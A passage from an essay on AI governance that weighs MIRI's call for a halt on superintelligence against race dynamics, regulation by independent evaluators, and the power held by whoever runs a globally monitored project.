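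A race also might not end in a monopoly. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If AI improves gradually, several companies and countries might reach superintelligence at about the same time and limit each other's power. But a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI systems speed up their own development enough, which would make MIRI's fear of a single winner much more plausible.

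Critics can also compare the agreement with regulated AI development rather than an unrestricted race. Laws could require independent evaluators inside the companies and public reporting, and could allow a regulator to stop a release. This would reduce the power of one to ten people without tracking every chip. Such laws would not satisfy MIRI, because they would let companies continue towards superintelligence, but they would address part of the concern about power while restricting liberty much less.

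The halt also does not remove the problem for good. Scher and colleagues would end it with a globally monitored project, and whoever directed that project would have at least as much power as the company owners they worry about today. The years of delay would let governments design safeguards first. Washington and Beijing would each have a veto on the Council, so they would decide when the safeguards were good enough.
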